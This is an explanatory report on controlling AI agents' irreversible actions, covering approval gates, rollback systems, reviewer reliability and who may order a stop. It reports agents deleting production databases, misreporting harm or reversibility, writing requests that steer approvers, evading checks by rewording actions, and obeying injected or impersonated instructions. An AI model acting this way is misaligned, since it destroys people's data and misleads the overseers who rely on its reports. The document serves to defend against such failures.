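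An average error rate can also mislead, because an agent that is wrong once in 1,000 actions overall could be wrong far more often in one badly arranged project. Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents and made a matched control for each that lacked only the hazard blamed for the harm, such as a database shared with the live site. Five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% without it. Differences between incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained 2%.

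The rule can also fail when a rare mistake could bankrupt the company. Suppose a mistake in some kind of change usually costs $200, but one mistake in 1,000 costs $5 million. The average loss is about $5,200, so a review prevents about $4.16 of loss on average, too little to justify the review under the rule. But a $5 million loss might bankrupt the company, and the money saved by skipping reviews could not then make up for it. The company should hold any action that could cause a loss it would not survive, whatever the average loss.

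### Small steps with an irreversible result

The rule assesses one action at a time, but the loss from an action can depend on earlier ones. Suppose the company has three backups of its orders, and each has an independent 10% chance of being unusable. The table shows the expected loss if the live database fails.

| Backups left | Chance that none works | Expected loss on $500,000 of data |
|---|---|---|
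| 3 | 0.1% | $500 |
| 2 | 1% | $5,000 |
| 1 | 10% | $50,000 |
| 0 | 100% | $500,000 |

The first deletion adds $4,500 to this expected loss and the third adds $450,000, although the two requests look the same. The gate therefore has to calculate the expected loss based on what would remain, or enforce a fixed rule such as "at least two tested copies must remain".

*Designing for Doubt* points out that an early irreversible step limits which corrections are possible later. In a migration, deleting the old database first would make every later mistake harder to repair, so the deletion should come last.

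Two steps that are harmless on their own can also disclose data when combined. Reading customer records and fetching a web page each change nothing, but an agent that has read the records could leak them while fetching the page. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that tracks the whole session. Once the agent has read data, the guard treats any request that could send data outside as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

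The researchers applied the guard to 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It would have held all 29 attack actions that they could identify, while a simpler rule that separated reading from writing would have held 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have required 1,904 approvals, nine more than the simpler rule. All 11 extra catches came from treating web requests as possible leaks, so the result provides little evidence about how well the guard would stop other kinds of attack.

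### Rules by action type, target and running total

The simplest rule holds back every action of a given type. For example, Railway blocks AI agents from running its command for deleting files from storage, so a person has to run it. Such a rule is easy to test, but the same type of action can take many forms. The deletion rule in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) covers file clean-up tools, database statements, cloud storage and posted messages, but not deletion commands that appear only in documentation or in a script that nobody has run. The paper reports that spelling out such boundaries helped the gate models catch more violations and raise fewer false alarms.

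A list of forms of action is also easier to get around than a limit on results. Wang and colleagues tested checks such as approved lists, restricted credentials and spending caps. Across five models, harm still occurred in about 4% of sessions, and in about 28% in versions designed to get past the check, often by changing only the form of the action.

Rules that hold back actions by type can also hold back too many. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two coding agents that deleted tables from production databases during ordinary debugging. Both tables were temporary ones that a developer had just created, so no important data was lost. The developers had switched off approvals because routine confirmations interrupted their work. A rule based on the action's target could have allowed these deletions while still protecting the orders table, which would give people less reason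 to switch it off.

A rule based on an action's target works only if the gate can determine what the target is. An instruction such as "remove the old database" may fit several databases, and a database labelled "test" may serve live customers. A permanent identifier specifies which database the agent means, but the gate also has to check whether the live site depends on that database.

The gate can also keep running totals of deletions, money spent and records changed, and hold further actions once any total passes its limit. These totals have to include the actions of the agent's sub-agents, because ten sub-agents with a limit of ten deletions each could delete 100 backups.

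### When a model classifies its own actions

The company could ask the agent to mark its own irreversible actions, but the agent may not recognise the danger. Wang and colleagues examined 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agent's text never named the hazard before the harmful step, although in 64 sessions the agent had already read a tool result that showed it. Nobody had asked these agents to classify their actions, so a direct question might work better. Gemini's final messages were also unreliable, omitting or denying the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

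Labels from tool builders are a better starting point, but they also differ. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a supplier mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these marks into their own classes and compared them with their draft labels for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, and the supplier's mark gave the lower class for 33 of those.

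Their draft labels are not a reliable standard either. Sufi reviewed 150 tools with help from an AI system and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of those ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were higher. Much of the disagreement was about what to assume about outside observers and who could make the repair. A gate should therefore treat an unlabelled action as irreversible until someone has checked it, which is also Waghmare and Sufi's default.

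### Agents that deleted production data

Wang and colleagues' catalogue includes 72 incidents that caused real-world harm. Data loss was the most common result, with 32 cases, and 62 of the 72 incidents involved no attacker. Public reports overrepresent dramatic failures, so these shares may not match what happens in all companies.

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the production database of SaaStr, Jason Lemkin's company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data and wrote that this "should never be possible", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

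The system lacked a structural separation between development and production. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could access the live database during development work. In Wang and colleagues' version of the incident, the project's tests recreated a table in the production database, so running them to check a bug fix erased 1,206 records. Current models erased the records in about half of the sessions. In the control, the tests used a temporary database, and all 15 sessions kept the records. A rule against delete commands might not have prevented the loss, because the agent only asked to run the tests.

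The agent also misjudged how reversible its action was, telling Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. But The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes, and Jack Vanlightly, who writes about software systems, reports that Lemkin used it and recovered his data.

At PocketOS in April 2026, the available undo did not cover the route the agent used. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the cloud provider. Railway kept a storage volume for 48 hours if a person deleted it through the website, but deleted it immediately if a program made the request through the application programming interface (API). Another customer had lost a volume through the API eleven days before the PocketOS incident. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the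 48-hour window covered only the website.

PocketOS also lacked separate backups. Its founder, Jer Crane, attributed the loss more to the surrounding systems than to the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. He noted that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, so one request deleted both. Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps offsite copies for disasters and now delays deleting the backups as well. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the API also wait 48 hours.

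Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion at DataTalks.Club to the agent acting on the wrong target. In their reconstruction, the agent relies on an outdated record of which cloud resources it manages and deletes everything on it. A gate that looked up the real resources before the deletion could catch the error. The evidence for this cause is weaker than in the Replit case, because no model repeated the deletion in their cloud version of the test.

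### Making actions reversible

Delayed deletion hides data from normal use but keeps it for a set time. It helps only if someone notices a mistaken deletion before that time ends. With a 48-hour window, a deletion at 6 p.m. on Friday becomes final at 6 p.m. on Sunday, possibly before anyone returns to work. The agent must also be unable to shorten the delay. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that keeps items for 30 days unless a user empties it sooner. An agent with permission to empty the folder could still delete the items permanently.

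Staging collects proposed changes and applies them together once someone approves them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that holding outside actions this way reduced irreversible mistakes. Staging offers no protection if the agent can also reach the service directly, as happened at PocketOS. A reviewer may also miss one dangerous deletion in a list of 200 changes.

A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. For the database agent, it could list the 14 backups that a clean-up would delete. The dry run may miss effects on other systems, and its list can be out of date by the time the real command runs.

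The wording of a tool result can also affect whether a model causes harm. Wang and colleagues added a note to tool results in incidents that models had often repeated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 58% of sessions when the note gave only the fact, but in 1 of 40 when it named both the hazard and its consequence. Other models still caused harm in up to 62% of sessions with the full note. A dry run should therefore show a warning such as "this deletes the only tested copy of the orders" instead of only a file name, but the gate still has to enforce the limit.

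Rate and spending limits restrict how much an agent can do before someone notices. The IET post recommends limiting the size of each change as well as the speed, with tighter limits for actions that are harder to reverse. These limits help least when a single action does all the damage. For example, a limit of ten deletions an hour would not have protected PocketOS. Losses can also build up within a spending limit, since $1,000 a day still allows a loss of $30,000 in a month.

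Some actions cannot be undone, so the delay has to come before them. The company could hold large payments until the next morning and let staff cancel them in the meantime. The delay only helps if someone checks the queue. It would also increase the harm when an action is urgent, such as changing a password that someone has published.

Backups under separate credentials protect against an agent that misuses every key it has. Fokou also proposes taking a snapshot before each destructive action, which preserves more recent data than a nightly backup. With nightly backups, the company loses half a day of orders in an average failure and almost a full day at worst. Neither method can recall an email or recover a payment.

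Restoring a backup can destroy data. When Waghmare and Sufi undid an agent's change by restoring the whole file, the edit someone else had made since then was lost in all eight tests. A merge that compared the versions removed the agent's change and kept the later edit when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the file as it was for a person to decide.

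### Estimating reversibility and restoring state

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the least developed capability. It distinguishes between correcting the agent's memory, reversing a half-finished task and undoing an effect on the outside world. Recent work addresses parts of this problem.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reversible an action is before an agent takes it. The system searches a handwritten list of which tools can undo which others, and builds a sequence of steps that should reverse the action. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores near 1, a cancellation with a fee scores less, and a step with no remedy scores 0. The action's overall score is the lowest of these, so steps scoring 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6 give it a 0.6. The system blocks any action that scores below 0.80.

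Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms firm, using six models. Average task reward, also scored from 0 to 1, improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. It rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the models on airline tasks, but fell from 0.38 to 0.17 for qwen3.5-27B in the shop. One likely reason is that customers sometimes want irreversible changes, and a fixed block refuses these too. Reward measures completed tasks, so the tests do not show how much harm the system prevented.

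*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for restoring state after an agent makes a mistake. The system saves the agent's files and running programs at chosen points. For outside services, it records how to offset each change, for example by keeping the old values of database rows before the agent updates them. It can then return the agent's files and programs and the outside services to the same moment, so that a local report does not describe database changes that have been undone. The system added 1% to 3% to completion time in system and database administration tasks. It works only for services whose changes it can reverse, and it cannot undo what outsiders have already seen.

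*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) chooses between actions by tracking where their content came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice into account B, but the invoice contains an instruction to pay account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice but must take the recipient from the user. A trained network compares the proposed payment with an alternative, either a refusal or another plan, and selects whichever it predicts will be safer and more useful.

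In a test of unsafe tool requests, PROVISO missed one of about 340 unsafe requests and blocked five safe ones. The best competing guard missed about 33. In a test with instructions planted by attackers, attacks on the agent using PROVISO succeeded in 0.28% of runs, and the agent completed 85.4% of its tasks. With SecAlign, the defence with the next-highest completion rate, attacks succeeded in 3.46% of runs and the agent completed 83.4% of its tasks.

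Nearly half of the tool requests in the first test were unsafe, which is far more than a company would normally see. The five wrongly blocked requests were about 1.4% of the safe ones. At 20 requests a minute, that rate would block about 400 of the database agent's safe requests each day. Yan and colleagues also trained the network separately for each test and did not try attacks designed to defeat it.

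PROVISO does not estimate whether an action is reversible, so it might approve deleting the last good backup if the user had asked for it. When it compares two full plans, it first tries both in a restorable copy of the environment, so the company must already have a way to reset that copy. A live payment service usually offers no such copy.

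## Whether the approver can catch a bad recommendation

Once the gate holds a deletion for approval, the approver decides whether the backups are deleted. The value of separating recommendation from execution therefore depends on how many bad requests people catch.

### What a review team lets through

Suppose the company now runs many agents, and the gate holds 200 of their actions an hour. At two minutes each, the reviews take 400 minutes of work an hour, which means nearly seven people working without a break. Suppose also that one held action in 500 is harmful and that the reviewers catch 80% of those. An eight-hour day brings 1,600 requests, of which 3.2 are harmful on average, and the number that get through is

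3.2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.64 a day, or about three in a working week.

The company will be tempted to hire fewer people. Two reviewers would have only 36 seconds for each request. If rushing means they catch only 50% of harmful requests, 1.6 harmful actions will get through each day. Even on the full team, a reviewer reads 240 requests a day and sees a harmful one only about once every two days.

### Automation bias and fading attention

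The 80% is an assumption, and research on automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it, suggests that it may be generous. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit code, summarises the research on people and distinguishes errors of commission (following wrong advice) from errors of omission (missing a problem the system did not flag). The administrator could make the first error by approving a bad deletion, and the second by overlooking a failed backup test that the agent did not mention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covering aviation, medicine and the military, which traced automation bias to how people divide their limited attention.

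Medical studies show how often wrong advice changes a correct judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI system's estimate. Across 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice 38 times (about 7%) and corrected a mistake 29 times. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so the rate was higher when the advice was wrong. Time pressure did not change the rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

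Advice can also improve accuracy overall while causing new mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and again after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When the AI's answer was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought its sources did not support it, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought the sources did. These groups are small, and the misleading sources may have accompanied harder questions, but the difference is large.

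Attention also fades with time. In an experiment the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and tried to spot its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Reviewing an agent's requests is similar work, because nearly all of them are harmless.

### How users of coding agents treat approval requests

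Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests from the company's coding agent. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because if one request in 500 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.8% of requests.

Many users switch off approval for some or all actions. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts disabled, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the program approve actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds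 of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt did not tell the user enough.

Anthropic also measured how often people catch a dangerous request. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the review team in the example caught 13.6% of harmful actions, it would let through about 2.8 a day instead of 0.64.

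Anthropic published this result to explain why it was making an automated alternative the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working on other people's projects and had little to lose. An administrator who would have to explain the loss of her company's orders would probably do better. The fall from 17% to 5% may also have more than one cause, since testers who approve quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

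### Rules that depend on someone saying no

Many governments rely on human review without good evidence that it works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies. Some bar decisions made solely by an algorithm, some stress that officials may overrule it, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that they all assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the research suggests that people cannot do what the policies require. He argues that such rules give a false sense of security, and that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) finds that a human in the loop is still becoming the default safeguard in US public-sector policy.

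People may also fail to act when they know the rule and have the authority to apply it. Airlines require pilots to abandon the landing and climb away, called a go-around, if the approach is unstable below a set height. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reports that about 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews go around in only about 3% of those.

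*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) draws on a survey of 2,340 pilots to explain this non-compliance. Pilots thought the criteria were unrealistic, had little awareness of the risks and communicated poorly about the decision. Managers paid little attention to the problem. Some of the non-compliance may be sensible, since pilots reported that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome. But an earlier study of accidents in which aircraft left the runway found that a go-around could have prevented 83% of them.

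An approver is in a similar position to a pilot deciding whether to abandon a landing. Continuing is the plan and usually turns out well, while stopping takes effort and delays everyone. Refusing a deletion is much safer than abandoning a landing, so approvers may be more willing to refuse than pilots are to go around. But if a company's reviewers think most requests are held for no good reason, they will probably disregard the rule for refusing them, as pilots often disregard the rule for going around.

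### How a recommendation shapes the decision

An agent can influence the outcome without executing anything, because it writes the request. Suppose the administrator has asked for a lower storage bill, and the agent offers a choice between deleting backups older than ninety days and deleting those older than sixty. The ninety-day option looks cautious by comparison, and she may not think of moving the old backups to cheaper storage, which would lose nothing.

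The request can also mislead her even if every sentence in it is true. If it leaves out that the recent backups have been failing their tests, she may approve deleting the only usable copies. A warning that storage will run out in twenty minutes discourages her from checking, even if the deadline is tight only because the agent raised the problem late. The agent can mislead her this way without intending to. If its training rewarded requests that people approved, it may have learned to write requests that are easy to approve.

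*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI systems can be when they try. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

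The AI systems' advantage over the debaters seemed to come from the amount of information they gave. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Accuracy mattered little, because participants could hardly tell which partners made false claims.

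These results only partly apply to approval. The participants were online volunteers, mostly discussing politics with a stranger for about 14 minutes, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. The administrator has about two minutes, knows the subject and can look up the backup tests. But she may have no quick way to check a claim about logs that only the agent has read. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but that decline would not help her, because the executor deletes the backups as soon as she approves. Limiting the length of the agent's message should reduce its influence, though in the experiment the limited AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

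### Fewer and better-chosen requests

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. Suppose fixed rules cut the held actions from 200 an hour to 20, which one person can review in 40 minutes, and with fewer requests to read she catches 90% of the harmful ones. If the rules also release 10% of the harmful actions without review, that lets 0.32 a day through, and she mistakenly approves another 0.29. The total is 0.61, only slightly below the original 0.64. If the rules release 30%, the total rises to about 1.2.

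*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. This comes from a simulation in which each prompt makes the next approval more likely, a fatigue effect that was assumed rather than measured. In the paper's tests, designs that bind each approval to an exact action completed all 97 harmless benchmark tasks with an average of 0.75 requests per task, so some kinds of work may need few interruptions.

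People also seem to judge larger questions more carefully. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans for reasons other than safety, such as taste. An irreversible step still needs its own approval, even when users review the plan carefully.

### What the approver should see

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. This may tell the user very little. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains.

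An explanation from the agent may not help the approver catch a bad recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased people's over-reliance on AI. In other research it cites, explanations reduced over-reliance because checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The sources in Chanda and colleagues' study could also mislead by making a wrong answer look well supported.

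The request should instead show what the action will do, in a form the administrator can check quickly. For example, it could read "Deletes 14 backups. Leaves 3. All 3 failed their latest test." The gate already gets the test results from the backup system, so it can write this summary itself. The IET post recommends a short packet with the proposed action, the main inputs, the reason, what happens next and how to undo the action. The reason depends most on the agent's own account, so the gate could show it last and keep it short.

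The administrator could also decide before she sees the recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. She might see the list of backups with their test results and mark the ones to keep. The gate would then compare her list with the agent's and hold any backup on which the two lists differ. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so it suits a few important decisions a day better than 1,600 routine ones.

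### Two approvers

If two reviewers each catch 80% of harmful requests and their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of harmful requests get past both. The example team would then let through 0.13 harmful actions a day instead of 0.64. The table shows how much of this reduction remains under less favourable assumptions.

| Arrangement | Staff needed | Harmful actions let through per day |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer who catches 80% | 7 | 0.64 |
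| Two unrelated reviewers who each catch 80% | 14 | 0.13 |
| A second reviewer who catches only 30% of what the first misses | 14 | 0.45 |
| Two unrelated reviewers with half the time each, who each catch 60% | 7 | 0.51 |

The third arrangement is likely if the second reviewer sees that a colleague has already approved the request, or if both read the same misleading screen. This is a human form of common-cause failure. There is reason for caution in aviation too, where airliners have two pilots but crews still continue nearly all unstable approaches.

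Two-person approval works better when the reviewers decide separately and use different information. One could check the backup tests while the other, from a different team, checks whether anyone still needs the data. Because this takes two people's time, the company should reserve it for actions that could threaten its survival.

### Planted test cases

A company can measure how often its reviewers catch harmful requests by planting harmless test requests that look dangerous. Real requests alone aren't enough, because the company often doesn't know about the harmful ones its reviewers approved. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

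If one request in a hundred is a test, the team sees 16 tests a day, or 320 in twenty working days. This is enough to estimate a catch rate of 80% to within about four percentage points. The tests may also help reviewers stay alert, since they see a bad request about once in 84 requests instead of once in 500. The executor must be unable to carry out a test request even if someone approves it. In Anthropic's study, the vendor changed only the text that the testers saw.

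Reviewers may learn to recognise test cases, and the people who write the cases can include only the dangers they have thought of. A high score is therefore weak evidence that reviewers would catch an unfamiliar kind of mistake.

### Refusal when time runs out

An approval gate needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. On an unstable approach, an aircraft lands unless the crew acts, so a distracted or hesitant crew is likely to continue. A gate can reverse this default by refusing any request that a person has not approved within, say, fifteen minutes. An agent then cannot avoid review of a deletion by claiming that it is urgent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's automatic mode has a similar rule, under which it refers the matter to a person after repeated blocks and ends the run if nobody is available.

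Refusing requests by default delays work but avoids losing data. Two reviewers who spend the full two minutes on each request can answer 60 of the 200 requests an hour, and the other 140 expire. Managers may then press reviewers to hurry or make approval the default. They should instead treat the expired requests as evidence that they need more reviewers or that the gate holds too many actions. Urgent actions, such as changing a password that has become public, need a fixed rule that the company has approved in advance.

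A refusal also has to hold when the agent tries again, as it will if it treats the refusal as an ordinary error. If each review has an independent 80% chance of catching the problem, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 49%. The gate should therefore show the approver any earlier refusals of similar requests.

Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines install automatic alerts for unstable approaches if they can, and think these alerts could be the most effective single measure. They also want managers to set targets for compliance and follow up every unstable approach that ends in a landing. A company could likewise review a sample of approved deletions each week to check whether reviewers should have refused any.

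### Automated approvers

A company can also have software approve or reject requests, often using another language model. This removes most of the waiting and avoids reviewer fatigue. In Anthropic's test, its automated approver blocked 89% of planted commands, and the rate didn't change with session length.

Anthropic had earlier tested a version of the approver on actions from its own employees' sessions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones. With so few dangerous cases, the true miss rate could be from under 10% to about 30%. If the example company got the same results, the software would flag about nine of its 1,600 daily requests, nearly three of them harmful. A person could review all nine carefully, but about one harmful action every two days would run without human review.

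Having people also review every request would help less than the separate catch rates suggest, because people and the software tend to miss the same things. In Anthropic's test, the testers refused 15% of the commands that the software blocked but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it allowed. If the example company's reviewers caught 80% of harmful requests overall, and their mistakes were unrelated to the software's, about 0.11 harmful actions a day would get past both. With the same overall rate, the figure would be about 0.38 if the reviewers caught only 30% of what the software missed.

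An automated approver probably has even more in common with the agent it checks. If both are language models with similar training and both read the same outdated record, both may mistake a live database for a test copy. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that deleting the database is safe. Using a different model helps somewhat, and giving the approver its own source of facts helps more. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from its approver so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

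For irreversible actions, the company can let the software refuse requests but require a person to approve any request it passes. Anthropic recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, even though its own testers caught few of the dangerous commands. That advice makes sense only if such changes are rare and the reviewer has the time and information to judge them.

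## Who may order a stop, and what the law requires

Building the stop outside the agent leaves open who may use it. At the database company, the head of operations has the authority to stop the agent, but the model's developer, the cloud provider or a government agency might also have reason to halt it. Perez divides the problem into four questions: what people can technically stop, who may order it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. Answering the first question does not settle the other three. A cloud provider, for example, can suspend any customer within minutes but may have no right to do so just because that customer's agent looks suspicious.

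### Operator, developer, infrastructure firm or government

The table compares four parties that could hold the authority to stop an agent. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Who orders the stop | What they know | How fast they can act | Why they might delay | Harm if they misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (the database company) | What the agent is doing and what a halt would interrupt | Seconds to minutes | They lose the agent's work | Falls mostly on their own business |
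| Developer of the model | The model's abilities and known faults | Minutes to hours | They lose revenue and reputation | Could cut off one customer or all of them |
| Infrastructure firm | Traffic and load, but rarely the purpose | Minutes | They lose a paying customer | Could take unrelated services offline |
| Government | Mainly what companies report | Hours to weeks | Political and commercial pressure | Could punish critics or favour some firms |

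The operator is the natural choice to order everyday stops, because it can act first and bears much of the loss if it waits. But it can misjudge the situation. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes agents that had email, chat accounts and file access. An owner who thought two of them were stuck in an endless exchange panicked and took one down, though a user had been prompting them every few messages. A mistake like this usually does little harm when the halt covers a single agent.

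A developer sees how its model behaves for many customers, so it may recognise a fault that one operator would dismiss as bad luck, but it also earns money while the model runs. *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) compares a company that governs its own AI to a soccer team refereeing its own match. Sawaf would move the judgement to a separate layer that monitors the system as it runs and whose decisions outsiders can inspect.

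This argument depends partly on how "governance" is defined, and a developer's decision to stop its own work can be effective whether or not it counts as governance. Perez notes that Anthropic rolled back some training of its Mythos Preview model in February 2026 and froze some training environments in April. Both decisions delayed Anthropic's work. But Anthropic disclosed neither until August, so outsiders could not judge at the time whether it had acted early enough.

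An infrastructure firm can cut off an agent whose owner nobody can identify or reach, but it often needs other firms to act too. When the Conficker worm began spreading in 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it. Perez quotes a participant as saying the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

A government can compel the other three and can act for people who have no contract with any of them, but it usually knows the least about the system. Perez sees this mismatch as the central legal problem, because the party with authority to halt a system may lack the means, and the party that profits from it may have no incentive to stop it.

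It therefore makes sense to give the operator a fast, narrow stop and to keep wider stops for cases the narrow one cannot handle. More people can have the right to raise an alarm than to order a halt. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge order one. The database company could similarly let any employee report the agent and have the on-call administrator decide whether to halt it.

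### Authenticating a stop order

Anyone can press the stop button on an escalator. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons because it feared pranks. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Boston ran a campaign about its buttons after a fatal escalator accident in February 2026. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes.

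Penalties can discourage pranks, and London's railway byelaws set fines for activating an emergency system without reasonable cause. Such penalties are a weaker deterrent on a computer network, where the person ordering a stop may be anonymous and in another country.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether a stranger could give an agent orders by impersonating its owner. A researcher adopted the owner's display name on Discord, a chat service. The agent detected the impersonation in the channel they already shared, but not in a new private channel. Perez recounts that it followed the researcher's instructions there to shut itself down, delete its files and transfer its administrative privileges. It had identified its owner mainly by the display name and the tone of the conversation.

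The agent was evidently able to check the sender's identity, but nothing made it do so every time. The host program could have checked the sender's account against a fixed list in both channels. The agent also treated the right to stop it as a right to delete its files and appoint a new administrator. If those rights had been separate, the owner would have lost only some working time to a false stop order.

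A stranger may be able to make an agent stop without impersonating anyone. In another test, an agent had named a researcher in a public post without the researcher's consent. The researcher rejected each apology and demanded more, until the agent agreed to leave the server and stopped helping other users. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to enforce that decision and kept replying whenever someone new addressed it. The agent's owner then told it that the server belonged to it and that it should remove anyone who wanted it gone, and the agent agreed to stay.

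Perez argues that the systems that authenticate a stop order, check the sender's authority and carry out the order should all be independent of the agent. Identity and authority need separate checks, because an administrator can prove who she is and still have no right to halt every agent in the company. A signed order should name the sender, the agent and the kind of halt, and, like the approval for a deletion, it should work only once. If the signature check fails, an expiring lease can still halt the agent.

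### How many people should have to agree

Requiring several people to agree to a stop protects against a stolen key but delays the stop. Suppose five people at the company hold keys. At night, each holder has an independent 60% chance of responding within five minutes, and each key has a 1% chance per year of being stolen.

| Signatures needed | Chance of a halt within five minutes | Chance per year that an attacker can order one |
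|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99% | 4.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 91% | 0.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 0.001% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | Almost zero |

In the earlier example, a needless halt cost $500 and losing the database cost $500,000. Suppose there is one emergency a year, and a halt that takes longer than five minutes saves nothing. If a halt requires one signature, the expected loss is about $5,100 a year from late halts and $25 from malicious ones. Requiring a second signature raises the total to about $43,500, almost all from late halts. For the same emergency, the second signature is worthwhile only if a malicious halt would cost more than about $800,000, which it might if the order covered every customer of a model.

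The company could therefore let one person halt the database agent but require two to restart it, since a late restart usually does less harm than a late stop. The figures are valid only if the theft of one key does not make the theft of another more likely, which would not hold if all five people used the same login system.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 withdrawal shows what can happen when companies and governments have not agreed on these questions in advance. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic released Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

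Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the order meant it had to disable both models for all its customers. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

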